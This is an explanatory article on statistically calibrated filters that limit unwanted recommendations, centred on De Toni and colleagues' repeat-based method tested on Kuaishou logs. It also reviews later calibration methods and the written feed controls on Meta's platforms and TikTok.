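The method assumes that users never flag a repeat that meets both conditions:

P(flag when shown again | no flag the first time, share watched > τ) = 0

Instead of watch time, a platform can use any other record that separates safe repeats from unsafe ones, and it can check in its own logs whether the record does so.

Such later flags were already rare on Kuaishou, and their rate falls almost to zero as De Toni and colleagues raise the cutoff. It rises slightly again at 50%, because few repeats are left and some of the flagged ones had very long first viewings. The assumption is therefore nearly, but not exactly, true on Kuaishou.

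### The algorithm on a small list

Suppose a feed has room for three videos. The safety score is the predicted chance that the user will not flag a video. For new videos, the last column is a prediction, and for old ones it is what the user actually watched. (The numbers are invented.)

| Video | Status | Safety score | Share watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarantula | New | 0.990 | 0.90 |
| Heron | New | 0.999 | 0.70 |
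| Beetle | New | 0.996 | 0.60 |
| Baking | New | 0.998 | 0.40 |
| Otter | Seen, not flagged | – | 0.95 |
| Kingfisher | Seen, not flagged | – | 0.80 |
| Prank | Seen, not flagged | – | 0 |

Without a filter, the user would get the tarantula, the heron and the beetle. The algorithm has five lines:

1. Find the threshold λ for the chosen risk level α. Suppose it is 0.997.
2. Keep the new videos with a safety score of at least λ, which are the heron and baking videos.
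3. Collect the old videos that the user did not flag and watched beyond τ. If τ is 50%, these are the otter and kingfisher videos.
4. Merge the two groups.
5. Rank the merged group by share watched and show the top three, which are the otter, the kingfisher and the heron.

Without line 3, the algorithm only removes videos. The user would get the heron and baking videos, with one place empty.

Replacement fills that place, but it drops the baking video, which had passed the filter, because line 5 ranks repeats together with new videos. Few predictions are higher than the score of a video the user has already watched to the end. In their follow-up paper, De Toni and colleagues describe the repeats as filling the positions that filtering leaves empty. To fill only those positions, a platform would have to rank repeats after the new videos that passed, which here gives the heron, baking and otter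 videos.

### How repeats can restore the guarantee

The guarantee can fail if a stricter filter raises the share of flagged items in a list. Removing items sometimes does this because it shortens the list. Replacing them with items the user has already watched can prevent this by keeping the list the same length.

The next table continues the previous section's example, in which one watch-time score both filters and ranks the videos, and the user would flag only the tarantula clip. The feed now has four places, and safe videos the user has already watched fill any gaps.

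| Threshold | New videos left | Flagged share, removal | Flagged share, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Tarantula, heron, beetle, baking | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 0.6 | Tarantula, heron, beetle | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 0.7 | Tarantula, heron | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0.9 | Tarantula | 1 | 1/4 |
| Above 0.9 | None | 0 | 0 |

With replacement, the share never rises. The strictest filter also produces a full list of safe videos instead of an empty one. But the tarantula clip is still the last new video to be removed, because repeats don't improve a poor score.

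De Toni and colleagues omit the proof, writing that the result follows readily from the assumption. It does if the list has a fixed length, there are enough repeats to fill it, and the algorithm filters and ranks by the same score. But their formal statement is about the merged group before the algorithm cuts it to length, and it can be false for that group. If the group consists of the tarantula, the heron and one repeat, the flagged share is 1/3, and removing the heron raises it to 1/2.

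It can also fail if the filter and the ranker use different scores, as in the five-line example, because a new video that the user would flag may move up instead of a safe repeat. A platform could avoid this by choosing the list first, then replacing each video that falls below the threshold with a repeat. A stricter filter would then only replace new videos with safe repeats, whatever scores the platform used.

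### The test on Kuaishou's logs

De Toni and colleagues tested removal and replacement on *KuaiRand*. They kept only videos that at least one user had viewed twice or more, which left 5,657 users, 117,695 videos and more than 3 million interactions. They used 70% of the non-repeat interactions for training, 15% for calibration and 15% for testing, and excluded every test video from the pool of repeats. Each list had up to 20 videos, and the results are averages over ten runs.

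The experiment tested the filter with scores from four models, one at a time. LightGCL and GFormer learn only from positive feedback, while SiReN and SIGformer also learn from negative feedback. A simpler network then ranked the remaining videos by how much of each it predicted the user would watch. Because the filter and the ranker used different scores, the fixed-length argument above doesn't fully cover the experiment.

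Because the researchers split the data by interaction rather than by user, the same people could appear in the training, calibration and test data. The experiment therefore shows how the filter handles unfamiliar videos for users already in the data, but it provides little evidence about how the filter handles people who have just joined the platform.

### A limit on risk or a reduction in it?

The paper uses α in two ways. In the theorem and the algorithm, α is a limit on the expected share of unwanted videos, so a smaller α means a stricter filter. In the discussion of the results, α is also described as the "target reduction in unwanted content", so a larger α would mean a stricter filter. The charts in De Toni and colleagues' conference version use the second meaning on their horizontal axis, which runs from 0 to 100%, but the text gives α = 0 for full removal, which fits only the first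 meaning.

The two fit together if:

α = (1 − desired reduction) × risk without the filter

Suppose users flag 0.2% of an unfiltered list. Reducing that by 50% means setting α, the share of the list that the filter allows to be unwanted, to 0.001. Reducing it by 75% means setting α to 0.0005, not 0.75.

Because of the calibration rule's safety margin, the smallest workable α is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration users. De Toni and colleagues reuse the same calibration data in their follow-up, where four users make up about 0.1% of the set, so n is about 4,000 and the smallest workable α is about 0.00025. If the unfiltered risk is 0.2%, any desired reduction above roughly 87% forces the filter to its strictest setting, even if no calibration user flagged anything.

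According to the text, both strategies met or exceeded every target with all four models. It places the successful results on or below the diagonal of a chart that plots the reduction achieved against the reduction desired. On such a chart, a point below the diagonal would normally mean that the filter fell short. The description would fit a chart of the remaining risk, so the wording or the labels may be wrong.

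### Ranking quality, list length and repeats

The researchers measured ranking quality in two ways. One is recall, the share of relevant held-out videos that appear in the list. If the list contains four of ten such videos, recall is 0.4.

The other measure, nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), also takes order into account. It divides each video's value by a number that grows with its position, adds up the results, and compares the total with that of the best possible list:

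nDCG = Σ [valueᵢ / log₂(i + 1)] / the same sum for the best order

Suppose a user would watch 90%, 60% and 30% of three videos. Showing them in that order gives an nDCG of 1, and reversing the order gives 0.79. If a filter removes the best video and shows the other two in the right order, the nDCG is 0.55.

| | Removal | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted videos | Often fell by more than the target | Fell by at least the target |
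| nDCG | Dropped sharply as targets became stricter | Dropped less |
| Recall | Dropped | Dropped |
| List length | Shrank, to nothing at full removal | Stayed longer, but could still fall below 20 |
| Repeats | None | Took every filled place at full removal |

Shorter lists may explain why removal overshot its targets. One flagged video is 5% of a list of 20 but 20% of a list of five, so the threshold may have to keep rising until that video is gone.

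Recall fell under both strategies because filtering also removes new videos that the user would have liked. Repeats may not be able to make up for this, because the researchers kept test videos out of the pool. If recall counts only test videos, a repeat can't count as a hit.

Replacement's advantage in nDCG depends partly on how the researchers valued a repeat. They used the share of the video the user watched the first time, rather than predicting how much the user would watch the second time. De Toni and colleagues give this as one reason nDCG dropped. It could also have made the method look better than it is, because someone who watched the otter video to the end may swipe it away next time.

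The award committee unanimously chose the paper as the best of RecSys 2025. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *ECAT scientists win Best Paper Award at RecSys 2025 in Prague* (2025) reports the award and describes the method as reducing unwanted content "without compromising accuracy". That claim is stronger than the paper's results, in which both measures of ranking quality fell as the filter became stricter. The centre is part of the European Commission, where several of the researchers work.

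### Why learning from flags didn't help

De Toni and colleagues found that SiReN and SIGformer, which learn from negative feedback, needed more repeats than LightGCL and GFormer, which don't, to achieve the same reduction in unwanted videos. This may be surprising, since models that learn from negative feedback have more information about what users reject. The remaining tests used LightGCL because it needed the fewest repeats.

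They call this result somewhat unexpected and attribute it to the small number of flags. SiReN's graph of negative feedback, for example, has very few lines to learn from. The resulting scores are less certain, so the filter has to discard more videos to be safe.

The models' design may be another reason. SiReN and SIGformer are both built to predict what people will enjoy, so they may not give flagged videos especially low scores even with more data. A model trained only to predict flags would better test whether learning from flags helps the filter, but the experiment didn't include one.

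### What happened without a watch-time cutoff

De Toni and colleagues also tested letting any unflagged video serve as a repeat, even one with no watch time. The method then missed its targets because users flagged some of the repeats. The researchers describe this as a shift between the calibration data and the test data.

As a rough calculation, suppose users flag 0.2% of new videos and, as in the Kuaishou logs, about 0.11% of repeats they had not flagged before. Replacing the entire list with such repeats would then reduce unwanted videos by only about 45%. A calibration that counts every repeat as safe could overstate this reduction as 75% or more.

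Requiring any watch time above zero was enough to bring the results back within the targets. Cutoffs of 50% and 100% also met them. Stricter cutoffs left fewer videos to choose from, so the lists became shorter and the method behaved more like removal.

The main experiment used the loosest of these cutoffs, so a "watched" video was any video that had played at all, including one the user had swiped away after a second. Such a video would rank low, but it could still fill a place when nothing better was available.

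At the other extreme, a cutoff of 100% admits only videos that people played for longer than their full length. This favours short videos, because *Counteracting Duration Bias in Video Recommendation via Counterfactual Watch Time* (2024) found that people replay short videos more often than long ones. It also found that few people stop in the middle of a video, so cutoffs of 30% and 70% should select nearly the same videos.

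### Boredom and narrower feeds

The Kuaishou data cover how people react to a video the second time they see it, but the algorithm could show it a tenth time. In the invented example, the otter video has the highest score, and it keeps that score and returns to the top of the list as long as the user doesn't flag it. If the user eventually flags it out of boredom, the assumption that a video that is safe to repeat stays safe has failed.

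Other research suggests that boredom is a risk. *CIRS* (2022) studied 7,176 Kuaishou users, using how much of each video they watched and how long they spent in its comments as indicators of satisfaction. Satisfaction fell when users saw several videos with the same tag within a short time. Those videos were only similar, so identical ones could be even more tiresome.

The research cited in *RepeatNet* (2018) found that people are most likely to return to things they consumed recently, but that the gaps between returns grow longer before people abandon an item, which is consistent with growing boredom. The people in that research chose when to return, whereas the filter chooses for its users. A platform could limit how often a video comes back and wait longer each time, though fewer repeats would then be available on any given day.

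Repeats can also narrow what people see. The pool contains only videos that the recommender has already shown the user, so it reflects any slant in the earlier recommendations. De Toni and colleagues acknowledge that repeatedly showing people the same content could increase polarisation. In their follow-up, they add that relying too much on repeats makes recommendations less novel and less likely to surprise users pleasantly.

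The method can bring back content that the user wanted to avoid. Suppose the user who can't stand spiders once watched a tarantula clip to the end, horrified, but never flagged it. The clip meets both conditions for a safe repeat, and it gets a high score because the user watched all of it. If the user still doesn't flag it when it reappears, the filter's measure of risk doesn't count it as a problem. This could affect many people, since most users flag nothing.

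De Toni and colleagues did not ask users what they thought of the lists, and they call for user studies of how repetition affects satisfaction. A live test could randomly assign people to shorter lists or to full lists with repeats. Counting flags would not be enough, because people may leave a repetitive feed instead of flagging items.

Repeats may be more welcome in music than in video, since people often play the same song many times. *From reproducible evidence to safer and more useful recommendations* reports that, in the journal version's tests, the method reduced unwanted items in a controllable way on both Yandex Music and Kuaishou.

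### Users with little history

New users haven't watched any videos yet, so De Toni and colleagues suggest asking them to choose some for the pool when they join. This clearly shows the platform what they like, but it adds a step to signing up, and a handful of choices won't fill many lists of 20.

The experiment may overstate the shortage of replacement videos for established users. Researchers can check whether a repeat is safe only if Kuaishou showed the video twice, and repeats made up 2.6% of what people watched, or about 120 videos for a user who saw the median 4,623 in a month. A platform running the filter could draw on every video the user had watched past the cutoff, which might be thousands.

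### Other ways to fill the gaps

De Toni and colleagues propose several other sources of replacements that they did not test, including videos the user has liked. A like is a clearer sign of approval than a long viewing, so using likes would probably keep the tarantula clip out of the pool. But likes are scarcer. At VK's rate of about one like per 35 videos, a user who saw 4,623 videos would have liked about 130.

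Another source of replacements is the watch-later queue, where people save videos they intend to see. The user wants these videos and has not watched them yet, so they avoid the problem of boredom. But an unwatched video can turn out to be different from what the user expected from its title, so the platform would have to check how often people flag saved videos before treating them as safe.

The researchers also suggest using lists of videos chosen by a community, which could help new users, who have no likes or saved videos either. These lists would be safe only for people who share the community's taste. For example, a list compiled by nature enthusiasts might well include a tarantula video, which would be a poor replacement for someone filtering out spiders.

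## Limits of the guarantee and later repairs

The filter limits the average share of flagged videos across users, not the share in any one person's feed. A limit of 2% still holds if 19 of every 20 users see nothing they would flag and the other flags eight of the 20 videos in their list.

### One threshold for light and heavy flaggers

De Toni and colleagues compared users who flagged fewer than one video in 1,000 with users who flagged more. At lower values of α, unwanted videos decreased more for the users who flagged less, while nDCG stayed about the same in both groups. They attribute the difference to the influence of frequent flaggers on the shared threshold.

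A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the four groups of Kuaishou users, from lightest to heaviest, flag 0.05%, 0.2%, 0.6% and 2% of their videos. The average is about 0.22%, and the heaviest group, 4% of the users, contributes 35% of it. Now suppose the platform sets a limit of 0.11%, half the average. The lightest group is already below the limit, but the shared threshold filters their lists too. If the threshold halves every group's rate, the lightest group ends up at 0.025%, while the other users average 0.24%, more than twice the limit.

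The result also depends on which users are in the calibration set. De Toni and colleagues studied only the 29% of users who had flagged something. Adding the other 71% would reduce the unfiltered average in this example to about 0.065%. The feed would then already meet the 0.11% limit under the calibration rule, so the filter would remove nothing.

### Calibrating by group or by person

The simplest repair is to run the calibration rule separately for each group of users. *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (2026) tests this on simulated data with three equally common groups, a loss between 0 and 4, and a limit of 0.5 on the average loss. With one shared threshold, the overall average was 0.497, but the hardest group averaged 1.091. Separate thresholds brought each group's average close to 0.5.

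Each group needs enough members because the smallest workable limit with n calibration users is 1/(n + 1). The 296 heaviest flaggers in the Kuaishou data therefore couldn't get a limit below 0.34%. A platform with hundreds of millions of users could find more heavy flaggers, but it would have to assign people to groups using earlier flags, because a new user's group can't depend on reactions the platform hasn't seen yet.

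Overlapping groups make the shortage worse, since somebody can be both a teenager and a heavy flagger. In a second simulation in the same paper, with 100 calibration examples and an error limit of 10%, a shared threshold gave a rare group an error rate of 12.1%. Calibrating every combination of groups separately cut this to 0.5%, but some combinations had so few examples that the method defaulted to its most cautious answer. Calibrating each group rather than each combination, then combining the results, gave 6.2% and was less overcautious.

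De Toni and colleagues also suggest calibrating a threshold on one person's data if there is enough of it, but for most people there isn't. The median Kuaishou user views only about 231 lists of 20 videos in a month. The lowest limit this much data can support is 0.43%, far above the rate at which most of these users flag videos without any filter. A limit of 0.05% would require nearly nine months of lists without a single flag, and the user's tastes might change in that time.

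Two methods already use separate thresholds for groups of recommender users, but neither controls unwanted recommendations. *CUGF* (Bisht, Gong and Xu, 2025) divides users by how active they are, then limits how often the list leaves out the item a user wants and how much that rate differs between groups. On Amazon office products, with a limit of 20%, one recommender missed the wanted item for 19.0% of one group and 19.6% of the other. *ENSUR* similarly combines a limit on risk with a limit on unfairness between groups. Neither result carries over directly to filtering unwanted items, because a longer list makes it easier to include a wanted item, while a filter usually has to shorten the list.

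### Giving each user a threshold without calibrating each user

A guarantee for every individual is impossible without further assumptions about how users resemble each other. A new user might otherwise dislike everything that the calibration users accepted, so only an empty list would be certain to be safe.

Marcondes e Resende, Graziadei and colleagues (2026), in *ReCIRC*, keep the average guarantee but make it fall more evenly. They first train a model to predict the risk for each case at each threshold. In a recommender, the predictions for two users might look like this. (The numbers are invented.)

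| Threshold | Predicted flagged share, light flagger | Predicted flagged share, heavy flagger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.990 | 0.08% | 0.80% |
| 0.995 | 0.04% | 0.30% |
| 0.999 | 0.01% | 0.08% |

The platform then sets one risk budget for everyone instead of one threshold. With a budget of 0.1%, the light flagger gets a threshold of 0.990 and the heavy flagger gets 0.999. The usual calibration rule then picks the largest budget at which the real average risk, measured on separate users, meets the limit. If the predictions are too optimistic, calibration lowers the budget. Bad predictions can make the filter uneven or wasteful, but the guarantee on average risk still holds.

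Marcondes e Resende and colleagues tested the method with a limit of 10% in eight settings, none of which was a recommender. In the next table, "Adaptive" is an earlier method that learns a threshold for each case directly.

| Average risk in the worst group | Shared threshold | Adaptive | ReCIRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting news articles by topic | 17.2% | 14.1% | 11.4% |
| Medical insurance costs | 20.2% | 20.6% | 12.8% |
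| Simulated data with uneven noise | 23.4% | 13.1% | 11.3% |

The largest improvement was in marking polyps in medical images, where the share of polyp pixels that the model missed in the worst group fell from 39.4% to 10.9%. In a letter-recognition test, the worst group's risk fell from 28.6% but was still 18.5%. ReCIRC had the lowest worst-group risk in all eight settings, although some of its leads over the adaptive method could be due to chance.

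Flags would be harder to predict than these errors because they are rarer. ReCIRC also assumes that risk never rises as the threshold gets stricter, so a recommender would need to repair the flagged share in one of the ways that work for the basic method. A user who hates spiders but never flags them would be treated as a very light flagger and get the loosest filter.

### When the filter changes its own data

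The guarantee assumes that calibration users and new users are exchangeable, but people's tastes and the supply of videos change. The filter also biases the data later used to recalibrate it. Suppose users flag 0.2% of an unfiltered feed, and the filter reduces this to just under a limit of 0.1%. A month later, the platform recalibrates using its latest logs, which contain reactions only to videos that passed the filter. Even the loosest threshold now appears to meet the limit, so the platform adopts it and the unwanted videos return.

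A platform can avoid this problem by leaving the lists of a small random group unfiltered and calibrating on those, though the people in that group won't be protected from unwanted recommendations. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) describes a related repair for training. It adjusts an existing recommender to estimate how users would rate an item if the system recommended it regardless of their past feedback. This can break the loop between recommendations and training data, but it doesn't set a threshold for flags.

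To handle gradual change, *Nonexchangeable Conformal Risk Control* weights calibration examples by relevance. A platform could, for example, count last week's lists more heavily than last year's. Heavy weighting leaves less useful data, which is a serious drawback when flags are rare.

Online methods instead adjust the threshold after each piece of feedback. Zecchin and Simeone, in *Localized Adaptive Risk Control*, describe the basic approach, which changes a single threshold in response to past results. Applied to flags, the rule would be:

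next λ = λ + γ × (flagged share of the latest list − α)

The step size γ sets how quickly the threshold moves. With α at 0.001, one flag in a list of 20 raises the threshold by 0.049γ and a list without flags lowers it by 0.001γ, so undoing the effect of one flag takes 49 lists without flags.

Adding up these changes gives a guarantee. Each flagged share above α pushes λ up, but λ can't rise indefinitely, because a high enough threshold produces an empty list with no flags. If safety scores run from 0 to 1 and λ starts at 0, then over T lists:

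average flagged share ≤ α + (1 + γ)/(γT)

The guarantee holds however people's tastes change, and even if a stricter filter sometimes raises the flagged share. But it applies only to the average over time. For example, one list of 20 spider videos, all flagged, followed by 999 empty lists, gives an average flagged share of exactly 0.1%.

The guarantee also takes time to become useful. With γ at 0.1, the extra term falls to 0.001 after 11,000 lists. If all users shared one threshold, a large platform would reach that number almost at once, but with a personal threshold the median Kuaishou user would need nearly four years. A larger γ would shorten the wait but make the threshold move further after each flag. With γ at 1, a single flag would raise it by 0.049. If most safety scores lie between 0.96 and 1, that is enough to go from filtering almost nothing to removing everything.

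Zecchin and Simeone replace the single threshold with one that varies from case to case, which extends statistical guarantees to smaller groups. The method approaches its long-run target more slowly as the guarantee becomes more local. They tested the method on image segmentation and wireless networks.

*CARE*, a method for recommenders, recalibrates when it detects a change in users' behaviour. It also combines several ways of building the list, favouring those that keep it short. Its guarantee concerns how useful the recommendations are, so it may show more items when uncertainty is high, whereas a filter for unwanted items would normally need to show fewer.

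A method can also meet a long-run average target when an overcautious month offsets a bad one. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026) therefore judge online methods by cumulative regret, a running total of how far they stray from the target. Their method detects both sudden and gradual changes, updates the calibration set to match, and achieves the best possible rate of regret. Their theory assumes independent data points, but a user's reaction to a video may depend on what the recommender showed before.

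### When a filter should leave the list alone

Recalibration can't repair a score that measures the wrong thing. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) distinguishes uncertainty caused by missing data, as with a new user, from uncertainty caused by a changed context, as when a longtime user's tastes shift. A system should be able to handle missing data by acting only where it has enough. That rule fails when the context has changed, because a long history can describe tastes the user no longer has.

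Doku tested this on 100,000 MovieLens ratings by leaving out a model's lowest-confidence predictions and measuring the typical error of the rest, in stars. For new users, confidence depended on how many ratings the film had. For later ratings, Doku tried two confidence measures, one based on the number of earlier ratings and the other on how closely five models agreed.

| Predictions left out | New users | Later ratings, by amount of data | Later ratings, by agreement |
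|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.057 | 1.027 | 1.024 |
| 10% | 1.027 | 1.021 | 1.008 |
| 25% | 1.012 | 1.035 | 1.001 |

For later ratings, selecting more strictly by amount of data eventually gave worse results than not selecting at all. Selecting by agreement between models worked better, although the error still rose slightly at one step.

Doku also trained a classifier to find exceptions, cases where the rating model would make unusually large errors. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a true exception above an ordinary case, fell from about 0.71 on the training data to between 0.61 and 0.62 on new data. Random guessing would score 0.5. Platforms that intervene only in exceptional cases may therefore pick the wrong ones once conditions change.

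Doku recommends that, before deployment, developers sort recent cases into bands by confidence and check whether accuracy rises from each band to the next. A platform could do the same with safety scores and flags. If videos scored 0.998 get more flags than videos scored 0.995, raising the threshold to a value between those scores removes the better videos. The platform should then find a better scoring method or leave that part of the list alone.

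### Dislikes that nobody reports

None of these repairs covers videos that users dislike but don't flag. If people flag one in 50 of the videos they dislike (an invented figure), a limit of 0.1% on flagged videos allows 5% of videos to be unwanted, or one in every list of 20.

Better calibration can't close this gap. Two users might watch the same tarantula clips to the end and flag none of them, one out of interest and the other in horror. Their logs would be identical, so any method that uses only the logs must treat them alike, even with more data of the same kind.

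Online methods can make the problem worse. When a user decides that the button is useless and stops pressing it, the system treats each list they see as free of unwanted videos. If that user has a personal threshold, the update rule keeps lowering it, and the feed gradually fills with the videos they used to reject.

The share of disliked videos that users flag has to be measured separately, for example by asking a random sample of users about videos they have just seen. If the survey confirmed that users flag one in 50 of the videos they dislike, a platform that wanted to limit disliked videos to 2% could set α at 0.04%, which would require at least 2,499 calibration users. The conversion would also have to stay accurate after filtering. It might not, because a filter trained on flags may be best at removing the kinds of videos that people bother to flag.

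### Limiting what the filter costs

Because filtering lowers recommendation quality, a platform might also want to limit that loss. Qiao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Conformal Calibration for Paired Recommendation Decisions*, compare a recommender's original list with a changed one, which may be shorter or in a different order. The platform shows the changed list with probability p and the original otherwise.

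For each calibration user, the loss is how much worse the changed list is, from 0 for no worse to 1 for the worst possible. The aim is to make p as large as possible while keeping the expected loss at or below α. With n calibration users, a simple rule is:

p = α(n + 1) / (1 + sum of losses), up to a maximum of 1

Suppose α is 0.4 and there are two calibration users, each with a loss of 0.5. The losses add up to 1, so p is 1.2/2, or 0.6. The rule gives the same answer if one user has a loss of 1 and the other has none.

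Qiao and colleagues' method, averaged conformal risk calibration, takes the size of each loss into account. It treats a loss of 0.5 as an imaginary coin toss that counts as either a full loss or no loss, then averages the simple rule's answer over every outcome:

| Full losses | Chance | Value before the cap | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
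| 2 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.10 |

The average is 0.7, so the platform can show the changed list 70% of the time instead of 60%. Capping the 1.2 at 1 before averaging would give only 0.65. The platform calculates the average exactly, without random draws.

The larger probability still keeps the expected loss below the limit of 0.4. Suppose the new user also has a loss of 0.5. Whichever of the three users is the new one, the other two give p = 0.7, so the expected loss is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. The simple rule would give 0.30, which is further below the limit than necessary. Qiao and colleagues prove that the limit holds for any set of losses, provided the users are exchangeable.

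They tested the method on six datasets of short videos, films, music, jokes and product reviews, with three recommenders and 200 calibration users at a time. Their utility measure adds a point for each relevant item and subtracts one for each irrelevant item, with more weight near the top of the list. Changing only the calibration rule raised average utility from about 0.172 to 0.183. The average loss of utility rose from 0.0111 to 0.0125, still within the limit of 0.02. The gain was similar on Jester, the joke ratings dataset, which they downloaded only after finalizing the method.

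The method can't improve a poor proposal. On KuaiRand, the changed lists reduced recall by about 5.5 times the allowed amount, so the platform could rarely show them. An earlier method without this limit achieved higher utility there by cutting the list to between six and nine items, but recall fell by more than 0.3. In a test on MovieLens ratings in chronological order, the measured risk exceeded its limit. The guarantee depends on assigning users to calibration at random and doesn't cover changes over time.

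This guarantee limits the loss of list quality, and adding a limit on flagged content isn't straightforward. Suppose users flag 0.1% of the filtered list and 0.2% of the original. If the platform shows the filtered list 70% of the time and the original otherwise, the average is 0.13%, which exceeds a limit of 0.1%. The platform would need a stricter filter, which might lower the filtered list's quality and so reduce the probability of showing it.

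### Putting the filter inside a learned policy

A filter normally works on the output of a finished recommender, but Si and Wei (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets*, adjust the filter while the recommender is learning. One part of the system, the critic, estimates each item's long-term value. The filter keeps the items whose estimates are close enough to the highest, and another part of the system, or the simulated user, chooses among them.

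After each step, the system learns whether the filter kept at least one good item. It tightens the filter slightly if so and loosens it if not, using the same kind of update as other online methods. The share of steps at which the filter removes every good item then approaches a chosen target. This guarantee holds even as the policy and the user's behaviour change, as long as the scores stay within a fixed range.

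Keeping a good item isn't enough if the policy never picks it. Si and Wei prove that the total loss of long-term value over a session equals the loss from the filter removing better items plus the loss from the policy choosing badly among the rest. They also show that the filter makes no difference if the policy always picks the item the critic scores highest, because the filter never removes that item. The filter matters only when something else, such as chance or the user, affects the choice.

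They tested two versions in KuaiSim, a simulator built from Kuaishou's logs, and in an adaptation of it for MovieLens. In all 19 configurations, the better version recommended a wider range of items than four standard reinforcement-learning methods, 1.11 to 5.21 times as wide as the best of them. Sessions were about as long. On the Kuaishou data, the version in which the simulated user chooses from the filtered set had the longest sessions, or tied for the longest, in six of ten configurations and was within 0.4 interactions of the longest in the other four.

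The simulator can check whether the filtered set contained a good item, even if the user never saw that item. This is harder on a real platform, which observes reactions only to the items it shows and would need a model of how users would have reacted to the rest.

The experiments rewarded clicks and likes but didn't measure whether users saw fewer unwanted items. A platform could reverse the signal, tightening the filter whenever a user flags something and loosening it otherwise. The long-run limit on flags would then apply while the policy was still learning, but it wouldn't stop the policy from changing users' tastes to gain clicks.

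## Written instructions and rerankers outside the platform

When someone flags a tarantula clip, the recommender has to infer whether they disliked the spider, the narrator or the music. Typing "no spiders" removes that ambiguity. Written instructions also don't depend on a history of flags, so they could help the many people who never flag anything.

How much a written instruction helps depends on how the software applies it. A hard filter removes every item that matches the instruction, however high its score. A softer control uses the instruction as one ranking signal among several, so a matching item can still appear if the other signals outweigh it.

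### Filtering by keyword

The simplest hard filter is a list of words. Meta's *User Control* gives the example of a vegetarian who uses the "Hidden Words" list to hide suggested posts with "meat", "steak" or "carnivore diet" in the caption or hashtags. The list can also include emoji. X's muted words are another hard filter.

A word list is easy to understand, but it misses some unwanted videos and blocks some unrelated ones. A filter for "spider" lets through a tarantula clip captioned "Rosie gets a new outfit" because it checks only the words, not the picture. It also removes Spider-Man trailers and recipes for spider crab. Adding "tarantula" and "huntsman" catches more spider videos but also blocks a few more unrelated ones.

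Meta also has broader switches that don't require users to think of words to filter. One controls whether the platform recommends political content, and another "snoozes" suggested posts for 30 days. Neither helps much if a user wants to remove spiders but keep herons, because the first applies only to political content and the second would remove both.

### What users can now ask for

Instagram's "Your Algorithm" shows users an AI-generated summary of the topics behind their recommendations. Users can remove topics, add new ones, or type what they want to see less of. According to Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025, since updated), the tool began with Reels in December 2025 and reached Explore in April 2026 and the main feed in June. A change made in one place applies to all three. Some posts carry a label, such as "From Running", that shows the interest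 behind the recommendation.

Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm* quotes Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, on how this became possible. Ranking systems have long placed similar posts close together on a kind of map, but the positions were only numbers. Language models can now describe a cluster of posts in words, which users can read and object to.

Written instructions can still add or remove the wrong posts if the platform's topic labels don't match the content. When a reporter added "snowboarding" to their Reels topics for Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*, their next visit to Reels opened with a clip labelled "snowboarding" that showed freestyle skiing. Similarly, a user who removes "spiders" could lose beetle videos if the software groups the two together.

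Instagram also limits what people can ask for. The tool rejected "ads" as something to see less of. It accepted "sponsored content" but gave no sign of whether that would change anything. Bell (2026) points out in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* that users can't ask for more posts from accounts they follow. Mosseri writes that Instagram is working on requests for people, moods and types of content.

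Facebook's version accepts ordinary sentences. *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a chatbot prompt where users explain what they want, and follow-up questions that may appear after they press "Interested" or "Not interested". The answers could give the reason for the choice, which the button press alone doesn't record. In an announcement quoted in *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations* (Sunil, 2026), Meta says recommendations respond within the same session.

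Threads users can write a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and asks for more or less of something. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) explains that the request adjusts the feed for three days, and that other people can repost it to apply it to their own feeds. One suggested use is avoiding posts about a television show the user hasn't caught up on. PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* notes that the requests are short-term and that the feature runs alongside the existing recommender. A three-day change is of little use to someone with a lasting dislike of spiders. A public request can also reveal sensitive information, for example if someone asks for fewer posts about miscarriage.

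On 16 June 2026, Threads added "Your Algo", a tool that builds on "Dear Algo", according to Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution* (2026).

TikTok offers keyword filters and a "Manage Topics" page, where users can choose to see more or less of broad subjects. TikTok says the topic controls do not remove a subject entirely.

| Control | What the user enters | What the company says happens | Hard filter? |
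|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Words (Meta) | Words or emoji | Hides suggested posts with matching captions or hashtags | Yes |
| Your Algorithm (Instagram) | Topics | Shows more or less of them in Reels, Explore and the feed | Apparently not |
| Your Algorithm (Facebook) | Topics or sentences | Adapts recommendations in the same session | No |
| Dear Algo (Threads) | A public post | Adjusts the feed for three days | Apparently not |
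| Manage Topics (TikTok) | A level for each broad subject | Shows more or less of it | No |

None of these announcements includes a measurement of how much unwanted content the tool removes. The nearest published evidence is Meta's own test of *Shape Your Feed*, in which dislikes fell by 2.74%.

### When behaviour contradicts the instruction

Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, notes that Meta combines written instructions with its existing signals, and asks what happens when the two conflict. For example, a user might tell Facebook "no spiders" and later watch a tarantula clip to the end, horrified. Meta has given a partial answer for requests to see more of something. Hutchinson reports in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (2026) that a newly added interest gets extra weight for a limited period.

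A simple formula for a soft control shows how behaviour could wear an instruction away:

new score = old score − s × match

"Match" is the software's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how well the post fits what the user rejected, and s is the weight on the instruction. Meta has not published its own formula, and the numbers here are invented. In the first section's example, the tarantula clip scored 0.75 and the heron clip 0.74. With s at 0.30 and a match of 0.9, the tarantula clip's score falls by 0.27 to 0.48. If each spider video that the user watches in horror adds 0.10 to the predicted engagement for the next one, three viewings raise the score to 0.78, above the heron clip again. If s also shrinks over time, fewer viewings are needed.

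With a hard filter, the platform would remove every post with a match above a threshold such as 0.8. Viewing wouldn't change that, because the rule doesn't use engagement.

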